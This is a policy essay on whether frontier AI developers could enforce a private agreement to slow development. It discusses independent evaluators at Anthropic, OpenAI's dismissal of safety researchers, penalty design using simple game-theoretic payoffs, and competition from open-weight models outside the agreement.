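EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

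Rivals' trust in such a team would depend partly on who pays it. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Accenture is a commercial firm and presumably charges for its work. Under an agreement on pace, members could pay into a common fund that appointed the evaluators and assigned them to companies, so that no developer could replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

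*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove non-public information from what METR publishes, but METR may disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

The first results, published on 5 November, tested both halves of this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that could suppress unwelcome findings would probably have suppressed the second one, so its publication is evidence that the review was independent.

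However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This reason is legitimate, and *Racing to the Precipice* gives it some theoretical support, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors.

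These redactions may matter less for an agreement on pace than for public debate. OpenAI would need a trusted evaluator to confirm that Anthropic had registered its new model on a certain date and had not used it for research before the wait ended, but it would not need to know how Anthropic trains its models. The evaluators would need the right to publish such findings without redaction and to report any refusal to show them the records.

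Six people can follow only a fraction of what happens inside a large developer. They would be more likely to notice a breach if they could watch a few things that are hard to hide, such as the schedule for the largest chip clusters, and if employees were free to tell them where else to look.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, put that freedom in doubt. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and said they concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

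OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say publicly what information was involved.

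Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that the company gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

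Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the communications. OpenAI may have had good grounds to act. A company that gives evaluators access has to be able to protect secrets they don't need, and its rivals would want the same protection before giving access themselves. An employee doing useful safety work can still break a sensible confidentiality rule.

The dispute could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI was entirely justified in dismissing the researchers. The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. An engineer who knows that a training run has exceeded an agreed limit might now hesitate to tell an evaluator. In the model, that hesitation lowers q, and a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the required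 d from 0.67 to 0.8.

An agreement could reduce the problem by listing the subjects that any employee may discuss with evaluators, including training schedules and the registration of models. It could also require a company to take any complaint about such a conversation to an outside arbitrator before dismissing the employee. The arbitrator's finding would also protect the company if the employee had leaked secrets. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that interviews with whistleblowers and protections for them might even be enough to verify how companies use their chips, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

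### Penalties without a government

A private body would have to rely on penalties that its members had accepted in advance. A fine reduces the expected gain from cheating by its size multiplied by q, the chance of detection. To remove the temptation, the fine must be at least (T − R)/q. With the earlier payoffs, the minimum fine is 2 if the others always detect cheating and 8 if they detect it one time in four.

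Suppose a month of secret training were worth $1 billion to a developer, and evaluators had a one in four chance of noticing it. The fine would have to be $4 billion. A company might refuse to pay once it had pulled ahead, so each member could deposit the money with a neutral third party when it signed. A deposit of that size is conceivable for companies worth more than a trillion dollars. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the likely harm, so a company that cheated might get some of its deposit back. And if cheating could win a permanent lead over every competitor, no practical deposit would be large enough.

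The body could also make a company give up the lead it gained by breaking the agreement. A developer that started a training run six weeks early might have to delay releasing the finished model by twelve weeks. This penalty fits the offence and requires nothing of the other members, but it works only if the offender is willing to comply when it has the strongest model in the industry.

Expelling a company that broke the agreement would be a weak penalty because it would free the company from the limit. Expulsion would hurt only if membership brought something valuable, such as warnings about security flaws or a certificate that large customers demanded. Publicity could be a stronger penalty, because researchers might leave a company that had lied to them about safety. Shareholders could also sue Anthropic, which is now listed on the stock market, if it publicly claimed to be complying when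 it wasn't.

The remaining threat is that the others will start racing again. This hurts them too, so after a single breach they may prefer to forgive the cheat, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear. The threat of a shorter punishment is easier to believe because the others are more likely to carry it out, and better monitoring allows shorter punishments. If detection were certain and d were 0.8, two months of open racing would be enough to deter a month of cheating. If the chance of detection were only one in four, the others would have to race forever.

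Milder punishments would also protect the agreement from mistakes. If evaluators had a 5% chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, and a single report ended the agreement, it would last only 20 months on average, even if every company complied. The companies would need time to answer an accusation and a way to resume the agreement after a false alarm.

### Companies outside the agreement

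On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, according to a calculation from benchmark scores in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone can download and run such a model, so its makers don't need a large sales force to take customers from American companies.

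If the American developers stopped improving their models for six months and Kimi's makers kept up their recent pace, Kimi's open model would catch up after three months and lead for the next three. Members of the agreement would lose revenue while giving up progress. At d = 0.9, the agreement in the earlier example needs an 11% chance of detecting a violation each period to hold. If an outsider's progress cuts R from 3 to 2, the required chance rises to 33%.

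An outsider does this damage only if it hurts complying companies more than cheating ones. If a cheap Chinese model lowered T, R and P by 1 each, the bar would not move. But a company that secretly keeps training can stay ahead of the Chinese model and keep its customers, while complying companies can't, so R probably falls further than T.

The three-month figure may exaggerate the pressure, because it compares released models and American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Chinese developers also benefit from American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. That seems right, though nobody knows how large the effect would be, and a developer outside the agreement could no longer gain much by copying once it caught up.

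Members could agree to loosen the limits when an outside competitor gets close. For example, they might wait 60 days before using a new model in research, but only 14 if an outsider's best model came within a month of theirs on an agreed set of tests. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar adjustment for regulation, with stricter limits if China adopts its own and looser ones if China speeds up. A clause like this would make companies more willing to sign because it limits what they can lose. It would also give every member a reason to exaggerate how well the outsider was doing, so the evaluators would have to run the tests.

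American companies outside the agreement would be a more immediate problem. If Meta or SpaceX stayed out, it could hire researchers who disliked the limits and sell to the same customers under the same laws. Including them would remove that pressure but add more companies to monitor, and any one of them could cause the agreement to fail.

How much an outsider can gain depends on what the agreement limits. If members halt training, their products age. Under Amodei's waiting period, or a rule that only older models may assist with research, members could still sell a new model as soon as it was ready. Their revenue would hold up much better than under a halt, and an outsider could catch up only over several generations of models, as the members' research slowed.
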